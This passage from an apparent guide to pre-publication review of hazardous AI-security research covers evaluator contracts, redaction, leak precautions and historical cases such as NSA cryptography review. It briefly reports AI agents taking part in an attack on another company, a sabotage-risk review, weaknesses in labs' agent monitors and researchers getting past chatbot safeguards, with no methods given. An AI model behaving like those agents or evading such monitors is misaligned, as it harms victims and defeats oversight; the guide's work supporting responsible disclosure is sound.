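A fee can still buy a favourable opinion if the reviewer hopes for more work. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and reports that some decline the money. Other business between the two sides may be a bigger problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published in October 2026, reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against evaluators assessing laboratories with which they have other significant commercial business. Anthropic had just named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first evaluator with staff working inside Anthropic, although the two already ran a joint business group. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent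 evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture is so large that it might well meet that standard, but it would fail the open letter's. Authors who ask reviewers only about shares and salaries would miss similar business ties.

OpenAI also handled objections well before releasing its gpt-oss models. It asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the models. In its paper, it listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. An author can keep a similar record privately, in case a reviewer later complains of being ignored.

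Only people who will see sensitive items need to sign a formal non-disclosure agreement. An employer's lawyers may take weeks to approve one. The agreement gives the authors a legal claim after a leak, but it can't retrieve the leaked prompts.

### What developers' contracts allow

Authors who test an unreleased model usually have to accept the developer's terms. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. One extract allows testers to publish research based on their work for non-commercial purposes if they reveal no confidential information without permission and OpenAI approves in writing.

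The broad definition of confidential information covers the testers' own work for OpenAI, the output of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester who found something alarming in an early version that OpenAI never released would therefore need permission to describe it, and might need permission even to mention the restriction. Another, milder extract ends most confidentiality duties after two years and exempts non-commercial research on models that are already public. Authors who can repeat a result on a public version should do so before they start negotiating.

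METR (called ARC Evals until December 2023) is an example of how such terms have changed. It ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found. It has since said that nobody should regard those tests as audits.

METR had considerably more material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic supplied drafts of its report both with and without redactions. METR could see what Anthropic meant to remove, and it commented on whether the removals were appropriate. One example was the increase in computing power between successive models, which was commercially sensitive but also mattered to the argument, because Anthropic's case relied partly on the new models being similar to earlier ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was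 very low, but acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's statements on trust and that the process wouldn't withstand a developer determined to cheat.

The terms of the investigation into the Hugging Face incident are the best documented. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions. OpenAI added one of the questions and chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. The investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, bringing the total to six days.

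OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general. Beyond that, it could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the records.

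### Whether a right of review lets developers suppress findings

Critics of these arrangements say that a company with the right to review a report can remove whatever embarrasses it. Developers reply that they check for errors and confidential facts and don't change the conclusions.

METR's publications are some evidence that developers don't routinely suppress bad news. Its report on Hugging Face described about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in an attack on another company. METR has also published reports of new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

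But published reports are a biased sample, because outsiders cannot count those that never appeared. In the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. METR also mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. The redactions it describes removed interesting supporting details but left the key claims in place. METR still considered these terms a real improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

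A company can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, it admits that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which a better contract wouldn't remove.

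The developers are right that removing the size of a training run differs from removing the news that a safeguard failed, but it is less clear that their contracts respect this distinction. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published contract extract requires written approval without limiting the grounds for refusal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over full reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with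 the facts needed to judge a risk, as the computing-power figure did.

Apollo Research negotiated better terms in November 2026 for a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

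These terms cover editing but not access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact them but aren't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. If a company chooses the staff, documents and dates for an assessment, it has less need to edit the report.

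The critics are therefore right that developers have had the power to suppress findings, but nobody has shown how often they use it. Authors have the most influence before they accept access, and the terms to ask for are fairly clear from these cases:

- The contract lists the only grounds for redaction, and an unfavourable result isn't one of them.
- The developer has a fixed number of days to respond, after which the authors may publish.
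- The authors may describe the terms, say where the developer removed something, and explain how the removal affects their conclusions.
- The authors may say publicly that they have withdrawn.

If the developer refuses all four, the authors should consider using a public model instead.

### Sharing the draft in stages

Few reviewers need the whole draft. The water-plant team could begin by sending a one-page summary to eight or ten candidates. It would give the subject, the kind of expertise needed, the time required and the proposed terms, but leave out the prompts, the control system and the safeguards that fail. That way, candidates who decline or turn out to have a conflict of interest will have seen nothing that could help an intruder.

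People who accept the terms receive the contested passages that concern them. The engineer gets the description of the simulation, the academic gets the results, and the former officer gets the forecast. The prompts and the list of failed approaches go into a sensitive annex for the hazard reviewer and anyone else who needs it to answer the review questions.

The hazard reviewer should read the material for every stage before the other reviewers do. The review is meant to check the authors' judgment of which passages are harmless, and the hazard reviewer can correct that judgment before the passages go to a larger group. Because staging splits up the draft, this first reading is also the best chance to catch passages that are dangerous in combination.

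Staging makes accuracy review harder. The academic may object that nobody can assess the two-thirds figure without knowing what the volunteers typed. The authors could then answer specific questions, or show the academic a few examples that the hazard reviewer has approved. If that isn't enough, the academic can read the annex under the stricter terms. Otherwise, the academic would be giving an opinion on a result they couldn't properly examine, and the authors would have to describe it that way.

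Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, even if all of them are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 2% chance of exposing the annex through carelessness or a hacked account. With three readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With ten, it is about 18%. A tenth reader should therefore have something to contribute that the other nine don't.

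Even careful organisations can have security breaches. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

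### Channels, named copies and a log

Ordinary email is a poor way to send the annex, because copies stay on servers, laptops and phones for years. A better and inexpensive option is a shared folder restricted to named accounts, with two-step login and an expiry date. Authors can also send an encrypted file and give the password by phone. Reviewers can read the most sensitive items in person, on the authors' own computer. They should also switch off any AI assistant that automatically reads their documents.

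METR (2026) published an account of its precautions in February. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and puts the level in the names of documents and discussion channels so that nobody has to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's output. A team of four doesn't need six levels, but it could label files "summary", "passages" and "annex", and refer to the control system by a codename.

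METR also lists easy ways to disclose sensitive information by accident. One is to put a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Another is to confirm that one doesn't have access to something, since people can then draw conclusions when one declines to answer. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses and review what went wrong, which only works if people can admit mistakes without being humiliated.

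Each copy of the annex should carry the reader's name on every page. A reader could still retype the text, but the name discourages casual forwarding and may help the authors trace a leaked page. The authors should also log who received which parts of which version, when and how, and whether each reader has deleted their copy. If a passage later appears on a forum, they can check the log to see whom to ask. The log should be kept in a different folder from the draft, because an attacker could use it to choose whom to hack.

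### Authors with nobody to ask

These steps are easier for people who already know specialists. Some people working on biosecurity in the effective altruism movement have complained that informal secrecy shuts out everyone else. Senior specialists disagree about what counts as an information hazard and may be unable to explain a decision without revealing the hazard. Newcomers have had few people to ask, because the staff of one cautious funder had great influence over the field and little time. They learn to repeat approved conclusions without knowing the reasons.

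Secrecy also makes it harder to argue for useful policies, such as stockpiling powered respirators in case of a severe pandemic. At $500 each, respirators for 1% of the world's population (80 million people) would cost $40 billion. Advocates have to justify that expense without revealing the details of the threat, and some outsiders have reacted with suspicion.

A grantmaker in the field replied that much of the opacity has nothing to do with hazards. Explaining decisions takes time, and organisations worry about donors and their public image. These obstacles are easier to remove. A written policy can help by stating what it does not cover. The *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) that the AI company Conjecture adopted for its employees, interns and collaborators applies only to information that could directly advance powerful AI, and explicitly excludes risks to reputation. Under a policy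 like this, an intern can at least ask whether a colleague is worried about advancing powerful AI or about reputation.

People in the movement have suggested several remedies. A manual of examples would take the fewest resources and would help with common cases, even if it had to omit the most dangerous ones. A hotline to a trusted specialist would suit urgent questions, but it would depend on one person's availability, and a careless text message could leak the hazardous information. A vetted online forum would allow real discussion, though every member would be another possible source of leaks. Authors could also ask at least five peers from different organisations whether to publish, which protects well against one adviser's quirks, provided that most of the peers see only the summary.

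An author without contacts doesn't have to wait for any of these. Specialists often answer strangers who ask a short question that they are well placed to answer. The authors of recent papers on the same kind of target are a good place to start, followed by incident responders who publish their investigations, professional associations, and the biosafety or research-security staff of a nearby university. A first message could be as simple as this:

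> We have a draft on whether a chatbot helps people break into a simulated industrial system. We need someone who has run a real one to tell us what our simulation leaves out. It would take about three hours in the next three weeks, and we can pay. The passages we would send you contain no attack methods. If you can't help, could you suggest someone who might?

The last sentence is often the most productive. Authors should confirm the identity of anyone they don't know using a phone number or address on the employer's website, and be wary of a volunteer who is much more interested in the annex than in the question. They can also bring in an experienced co-author, who can approach reviewers in their own name. Authors who plan to submit to a conference can send the program chairs only the summary beforehand and ask whether they know a suitable reader.

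Approaching the model's developer requires more care. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Their terms of service prohibited much safety testing, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish good-faith research. Developers may have changed their terms since February 2025, so anyone who got past a chatbot's safeguards without permission should read the current policy, and preferably talk to a university lawyer, before telling the company how they did it.

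## Consulting a government before publication

A government may know things about a threat that no other reviewer does, such as what criminals have said on a tapped phone or which defences an industry has installed without announcing them. Some officials can also act on a draft by warning the operators of a vulnerable system, and in a few cases they can make it a crime to publish. Consulting a government therefore has greater potential benefits and risks for authors than consulting an engineer.

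The best-documented attempt to organise such consultation began in American cryptography around 1980, after three years of threats and misunderstandings.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s it had nearly all the country's expertise in codes. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford worked out a way for people to communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had done this without access to classified material, but an internal NSA history says the agency regarded the technique as classified.

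*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, describes a 1977 dispute over cryptography research. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had scheduled a symposium that included several important cryptography papers. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that presenting them might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under arms export law. He gave only his home address, but was later found to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). The IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government did nothing. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on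 his own initiative.

The letter still led researchers at MIT to stop distributing their paper, on lawyers' advice, until someone could review the threat, according to ACM (1994), a history of the dispute from the Association for Computing Machinery. The researchers could not easily tell whether the letter expressed the agency's position or only an employee's private opinion.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret from everyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date, and didn't mention any right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders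 in 1978. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 patent secrecy orders over forty years, and that no judge had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

In 1979 Inman warned in a speech that open publication of cryptography research harmed national security, and that the NSA would ask for legal power to limit it unless someone found a satisfactory solution. The NSA also offered to fund the cryptographic part of a project by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, who had applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for funding. Adleman feared that the NSA would then review his results and classify them. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund such work.

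### The voluntary scheme and its results

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. They rejected this partly because they couldn't tell how much secrecy was needed, since none of them had sought or received a security clearance for the task. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

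Under the scheme they recommended, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each one promptly and explain any proposed change, deletion or delay as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply with the result.

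The government appointed all five members of the appeal committee, so the committee was less independent than its three-to-two majority made it look. This would have been a serious flaw in a compulsory system, but the system was voluntary, and a researcher who lost an appeal could still publish.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also thought a voluntary system might be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

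By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two (4.3%) had implications for national security, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, shows a similar rate over a longer period. Authors had submitted about 200 papers by 1984, and the NSA said it had challenged nine (4.5%), of which the authors modified six and withdrew three.

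The two-year experiment was still running in 1994, when ACM reported that the NSA had made few requests and that researchers no longer felt imposed upon. The agency apparently once helped researchers get a patent secrecy order lifted. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) agrees that the experiment seems to have done research no lasting harm, but it relies on ACM for this, so the two reports amount to one piece of evidence. Neither report could include people who avoided the subject or never submitted their papers. Davida's fear of compulsion doesn't seem to have come true in this period. In 1987 the NSA still had no statutory power to review independent research before publication.

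The NSA had its own complaints. It disliked the precedent and thought it was dangerous for security review and journal review to happen at the same time. Above all, it worried that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, might slip through the system and do serious damage. Because a single paper could do that damage, a low rate of objections did little to reassure the agency. It expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

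### Whether the scheme would work for AI

Wallerstein declined to say whether other fields should copy the scheme, but he listed the conditions that had helped it. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused problems. One agency had the main interest in the subject, and it was technically competent because it used cryptography itself. He thought other areas of science lacked these conditions, which made it much harder for a government to judge what any one paper meant for national security.

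AI falls far short of the first condition, since a single large conference now receives more than ten thousand submissions a year. A screening question like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would remove most of them, and an agency might be able to read the rest. But the authors would still be spread over many countries and be strangers to each other and to the agency.

The lack of a single competent agency is probably a bigger obstacle. The NSA could compare a new paper with codes it used or wanted to break, but no agency has the knowledge to assess the whole water-plant draft. One office knows about AI models, another about industrial equipment, and the police know about gangs. Each might find nothing wrong with its own part of the draft, and none would be responsible for noticing that two of the parts are dangerous together.

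A competent agency can also have mixed motives. The NSA wanted American messages to be secure and foreign ones to be readable, so better public encryption helped protect American messages but made foreign ones harder to read. A modern agency that breaks into computers to gather intelligence may likewise prefer that a flaw stay unpublished because it hopes to exploit the flaw. Authors should give more weight to an objection from an office whose only job is defence, or at least ask any other office to explain how publication would harm the public.

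A narrow version of the scheme might still work where one body clearly knows most, as with nuclear weapons. Individual authors can also copy its better parts by asking an agency for reasons, a prompt answer and the name of someone more senior to hear a disagreement. Similarly, the NSF agreed in 1977 to send research proposals to the NSA but refused to accept a recommendation against funding that came without reasons. Authors shouldn't copy the scheme's simultaneous timing, though, because a paper sent to an agency, a journal and a preprint server on the same day may be public before an official opens it.

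### The botulinum paper and the meaning of silence

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford published a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Wein had consulted officials months before, but the government still objected at the last moment.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | Wein discussed the work with the dairy industry and with officials from the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
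| Afterwards | An HHS emergency-preparedness official asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing and assumed there was no problem |
| Late May 2005 | PNAS had accepted the paper and was about to publish it when an HHS assistant secretary objected. The journal held it back |
| June 2005 | Academy and government officials met to discuss it |
| 28 June 2005 | PNAS published the paper without substantive changes, about four weeks late |

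The table mostly follows CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, which relies on Wein for the early events. CBS News gives 30 May as the planned publication date, while Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, gives 25 May. McCook, in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*, confirms the four-week delay.

A more important disagreement is about whether HHS replied at all. Two days after publication, Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, summarised the case in slides for a US advisory board, *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005). He reported that HHS had advised against publication, but that Wein denied getting a response. Perhaps someone wrote a reply that never arrived, or gave advice in a meeting that Wein didn't recognise as an objection. Either way, nobody had a written answer that both sides accepted. Campbell also notes that HHS contacted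 the Academy only after a reporter had been in touch, which suggests that HHS had not been studying the draft carefully all those months.

The Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the paper contained nothing important to a terrorist that wasn't already available online. HHS still disagreed, and its spokesman told CBS News that HHS, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences if things went wrong. This is a fair point, but it also shows why an official may lean towards refusal. A department will be blamed if a published paper helps an attacker, but will get little credit if one persuades an industry to improve its defences.

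The dispute over secrecy drew attention away from whether the model was right. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the dairy industry's trade association argued that one of the model's key assumptions came from research on other foods. Two studies on milk had more reassuring results, but neither was public. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, also found great uncertainty in the estimates. The association's members had an obvious interest in reassuring milk buyers, but Alberts also said he had learned from the June meetings that processing had improved since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper's estimates implied. Only officials or the industry could have told Wein this, and although he had met both in the autumn, the published model didn't take it into account.

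So an author who approaches a government should ask a question about accuracy as well as one about hazard. An official may be unable to share an unpublished study, but may be free to say that an estimate looks much too high. The request should also make it hard for either side to misread silence. The water-plant team might write:

> We plan to post a paper on AI and attacks on industrial systems on 12 March. The attached summary contains no methods. Could you tell us by 12 February whether your office wants to read the draft, and who there can give its official view? We would also like to know if you think our main estimate is badly wrong, even if you can't say why. We won't treat silence as approval, but if you don't reply, we will have to make our decision based on other advice.

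If the office doesn't reply, the team should telephone, and then try a second office. It shouldn't treat silence as approval or as an objection, and it shouldn't wait indefinitely, since the office may simply have too many messages to answer. After two or three recorded attempts, the team can reasonably rely on its other hazard reviewers. It shouldn't then write in the paper that it consulted the government, because readers will assume that the government answered.

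### How often security reviews change a decision

PNAS had a security procedure because a group of journal editors agreed in January 2003 to modify or refuse papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. Campbell's slides include an early count of the results, up to June 2005.

| Publisher | Papers given special attention | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | "Several" sent to outside advisers | None |
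| *Science* | Not stated | None, marked "to be checked" |
| American Society for Microbiology | More than 500 involving tightly regulated pathogens and toxins | None withheld |
| PNAS | More than 100 mentions of the agents that most worry US biodefence planners | None until the botulinum paper, which it delayed |

These are different kinds of review. *Nature* used advisers with defence connections, including scientists at US national laboratories and at Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory. It asked them broadly whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons, because it didn't think a checklist could anticipate unexpected risks. At the American Society for Microbiology, a journal editor and the chair of the publications board read the manuscripts. The PNAS figure counts papers that mention an agent, some of which may have been routine.

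The simplest explanation for the low numbers is that hardly any of these papers were dangerous. The microbiology figure is large enough to put a rough upper limit on how often reviewers refuse. If they had a 0.6% chance of withholding each paper, independently, the chance of 500 papers passing without a refusal would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than 0.6%. But the refusal rate equals the rate of dangerous papers only if the reviewers recognised every dangerous one.

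Editors and reviewers may have missed hazards. An editor who has spent a career studying a pathogen may not know what a terrorist group lacks. Reviewers may also have noticed hazards and let them pass, because refusing a paper is drastic and nobody could offer a middle option. Or the system may have worked earlier, with authors removing details before submission or deciding not to submit. Knowing that no papers were withheld also doesn't show us how many authors made small cuts along the way.

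The NSA objected to about one paper in twenty, a much higher rate, perhaps partly because it counted requested changes as well as refusals. It also knew exactly which secrets it was protecting, and could ask for a change without defending the decision to a journal's readers. The comparison doesn't show which reviewers judged the risks more accurately. A better test would be to give a second panel a random sample of approved papers, without telling it the first decision, and see how often it objects.

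A reviewer's record of approvals isn't informative unless an author has some idea of what that reviewer would refuse. Before sending a draft, it helps to ask the reviewer for an example, described only in general terms, of something they once advised against publishing.

### The H5N1 papers, where the advisers changed their minds

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which Campbell had addressed in 2005. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers while the debate continued.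 In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

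Defenders of the reversal said that the revised papers were clearer about the danger and that new information had strengthened the case for public health benefits. Another reason for the reversal was that the December advice had assumed officials could give the missing details to the scientists and health agencies who needed them, and nobody had found a workable way to do it. But Michael Osterholm, a member who remained opposed, complained that the organisers of the March meeting had chosen its speakers and agenda to produce the reversal.

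Both explanations could be partly true. Either way, a board of specialists with access to secret briefings reached opposite conclusions in about three months. Authors should therefore also log which options were available when an official gave advice, because "remove the methods" means something different if there is a trusted place to put them. They also shouldn't expect one department's approval to settle the matter for another government. The Dutch authorities told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

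### Whom to approach in the US, the UK and the EU

The public bodies that deal with AI security are the right places to start because they can usually say which colleague should read a draft, although none of them exists to clear academic manuscripts. The US and UK institutes both changed their names and priorities in 2025, so authors should check each body's website for its current contact details and terms.

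| | AI models and their misuse | Software flaws and vulnerable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| UK | AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| EU | AI Office of the European Commission | The computer security incident response team that each member state names to coordinate disclosure |

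An American water-plant team could send its summary to the first two, and perhaps also to the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on the security of water companies. Someone who finds a possible crime in progress, rather than a weakness, should go to the police or, in the US, to an FBI field office.

A public body may have to release a draft even if it is marked "confidential". Anyone can request US agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts some material, such as confidential commercial information, but the agency decides whether an exemption applies, and a court may overrule it. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a department with similar duties, but the National Cyber Security Centre is not covered by the UK's freedom of information law because it is part of GCHQ. The European Commission must also consider requests for its documents, although the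 EU's AI Act requires it to protect confidential information it obtains while enforcing the Act. In the EU, people who report a software flaw to their national response team can ask to remain anonymous.

The water-plant team should therefore send only the one-page summary at first, and ask who could read the full draft, whether the office might have to release it, and whether the office would share it with other agencies. The team should also ask whether the paper may report the office's advice. In the Paraphrase Project, the biosecurity study mentioned earlier, a US official's advice contributed to the decision about what to publish.

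Officials sometimes offer a classified briefing instead of an answer. The briefing may explain an objection that otherwise makes no sense, but anyone who accepts it takes on a legal duty to protect what they hear, and may later struggle to show that a sentence in the paper didn't come from the briefing. Members of the cryptography study group, by contrast, stayed free to speak but couldn't judge the NSA's case. For most authors it is better to decline the briefing and ask the official to name the passage that causes concern without explaining the objection.

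### Classification, export control and grants

Three kinds of law can restrict a paper even when consultation is otherwise voluntary. This section only outlines them, so an author whose draft seems to fall under one should talk to a lawyer before sending the sensitive annex to anyone.

The US government generally can't classify research that a private person did without government money or secret information. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes a 1978 rule that says this, and the order that President Obama signed in 2009 likewise limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about them is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Office of Technology Assessment describes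 how the government obtained a court order in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to use public sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information. The same law could apply to a team testing what a chatbot can reveal about nuclear weapons, since it isn't obvious that relying on public sources or having an AI write the information would be a defence. Britain also makes it an offence to disclose certain information about nuclear security.

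Patents are a smaller exception. The law behind Davida's secrecy order is still in force, so anyone who files for a patent on a security method gives the government a chance to impose a similar order.

**Export control.** Governments require licences to send some technical information abroad, and showing it to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export. In 1982 the Defense Department used such rules to force about 100 unclassified papers to be withdrawn from an optics meeting. Most machine-learning results fall outside the controls, but some information about pathogens, nuclear equipment and tools for breaking into computers is covered.

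US export rules exempt published information and most basic research, as long as the researchers are free to publish it and intend to. If the water-plant team decides never to publish the annex, the annex no longer meets that condition, and sending it to a reviewer in another country may need a licence even though sending the rest of the paper doesn't. The team may also need a licence if it accepts a funder's or agency's restriction on publishing. Most research universities have an export-control office that can tell the team within a few days whether it needs a licence.

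**Grants and contracts.** A funder can ask for more than the law requires. When the NSF funded Adleman's cryptography project in December 1980, the award letter required him to report any results that might need classification, let the NSF review them before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT refused similar wording for Ronald Rivest, another inventor of RSA, and negotiated different terms. MIT thought the clause was unnecessary, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment.

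A 1985 presidential directive made classification the normal way to control federally funded basic research and ruled out other restrictions on publishing it, except those in existing laws, which include export control. Individual awards can also contain their own terms. A White House order of May 2025 told agencies to replace the federal policy on dangerous dual-use research, so biologists should also ask their funder which version applies to their award. Researchers should ask such questions before signing. Rivest's grant didn't arrive until September 1981, nine months after Adleman's, but its wording was acceptable to his university.

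## Getting useful answers on contested claims

In April 2025, two researchers at the business school MIT Sloan and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 incidents to attackers who used AI. About six months later, security practitioners publicly criticized the figure and MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. Reviewers could have raised nearly all of the objections before publication, and some of them required no knowledge of security.

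### What reviewers could have caught in the MIT Sloan paper

The main objection was that the paper had no evidence that AI was involved. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher, complained that it counted an attack if the group behind it used AI for anything at all, and that it never explained how the authors knew even that. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said they didn't use AI. An incident responder who had dealt with those groups could have tested the claim by asking the authors, "What did you see AI do, and in which incident?" The answer would have mattered most for LockBit, which carried out 815 of the 2,272 attacks that the paper linked to AI.

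Hutchins's complaint is slightly too strong. The paper has a footnote with a source for each of the eight groups it counts as AI-enabled, but the sources are weak. For four groups, which account for 1,707 attacks, or three quarters of the total for AI-enabled groups, the paper cites advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the source is a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is no evidence about 2024. Only the source for FunkSec, with 74 attacks, has a title describing a group that already used AI.

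In an hour or two, a student could check which sentence in each source supports the claim. Authors should have someone do this before they use up a specialist's time.

Critics also mocked the paper for including malware from before the current wave of AI. Police had dismantled Emotet years earlier, and Hutchins noted that one group had died out before the first GPT model. Siegel and colleagues also listed WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. These mistakes affect the headline figure less than the critics implied, since the old names are only illustrations and aren't in the count. But a reader who recognises one mistake will stop trusting the rest of the paper. A malware analyst would have caught the mistakes if asked when each program was last active and what AI its makers could have used at the time.

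The objection about ties to a vendor is partly right. The title page gives the job titles of the two Safe Security employees, so nobody hid their involvement. But it doesn't mention the board seats or the funding. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who led the criticism, described the board as a technical advisory board, which is a looser tie. Gooding adds that the company sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk, and that the authors urged readers to use AI to manage such risk and cited the company's own marketing. None of this makes the figure wrong, but it gives readers a reason to check it. The authors are the people to ask about who pays them, whose boards they sit on, and who would sell more if readers took their advice.

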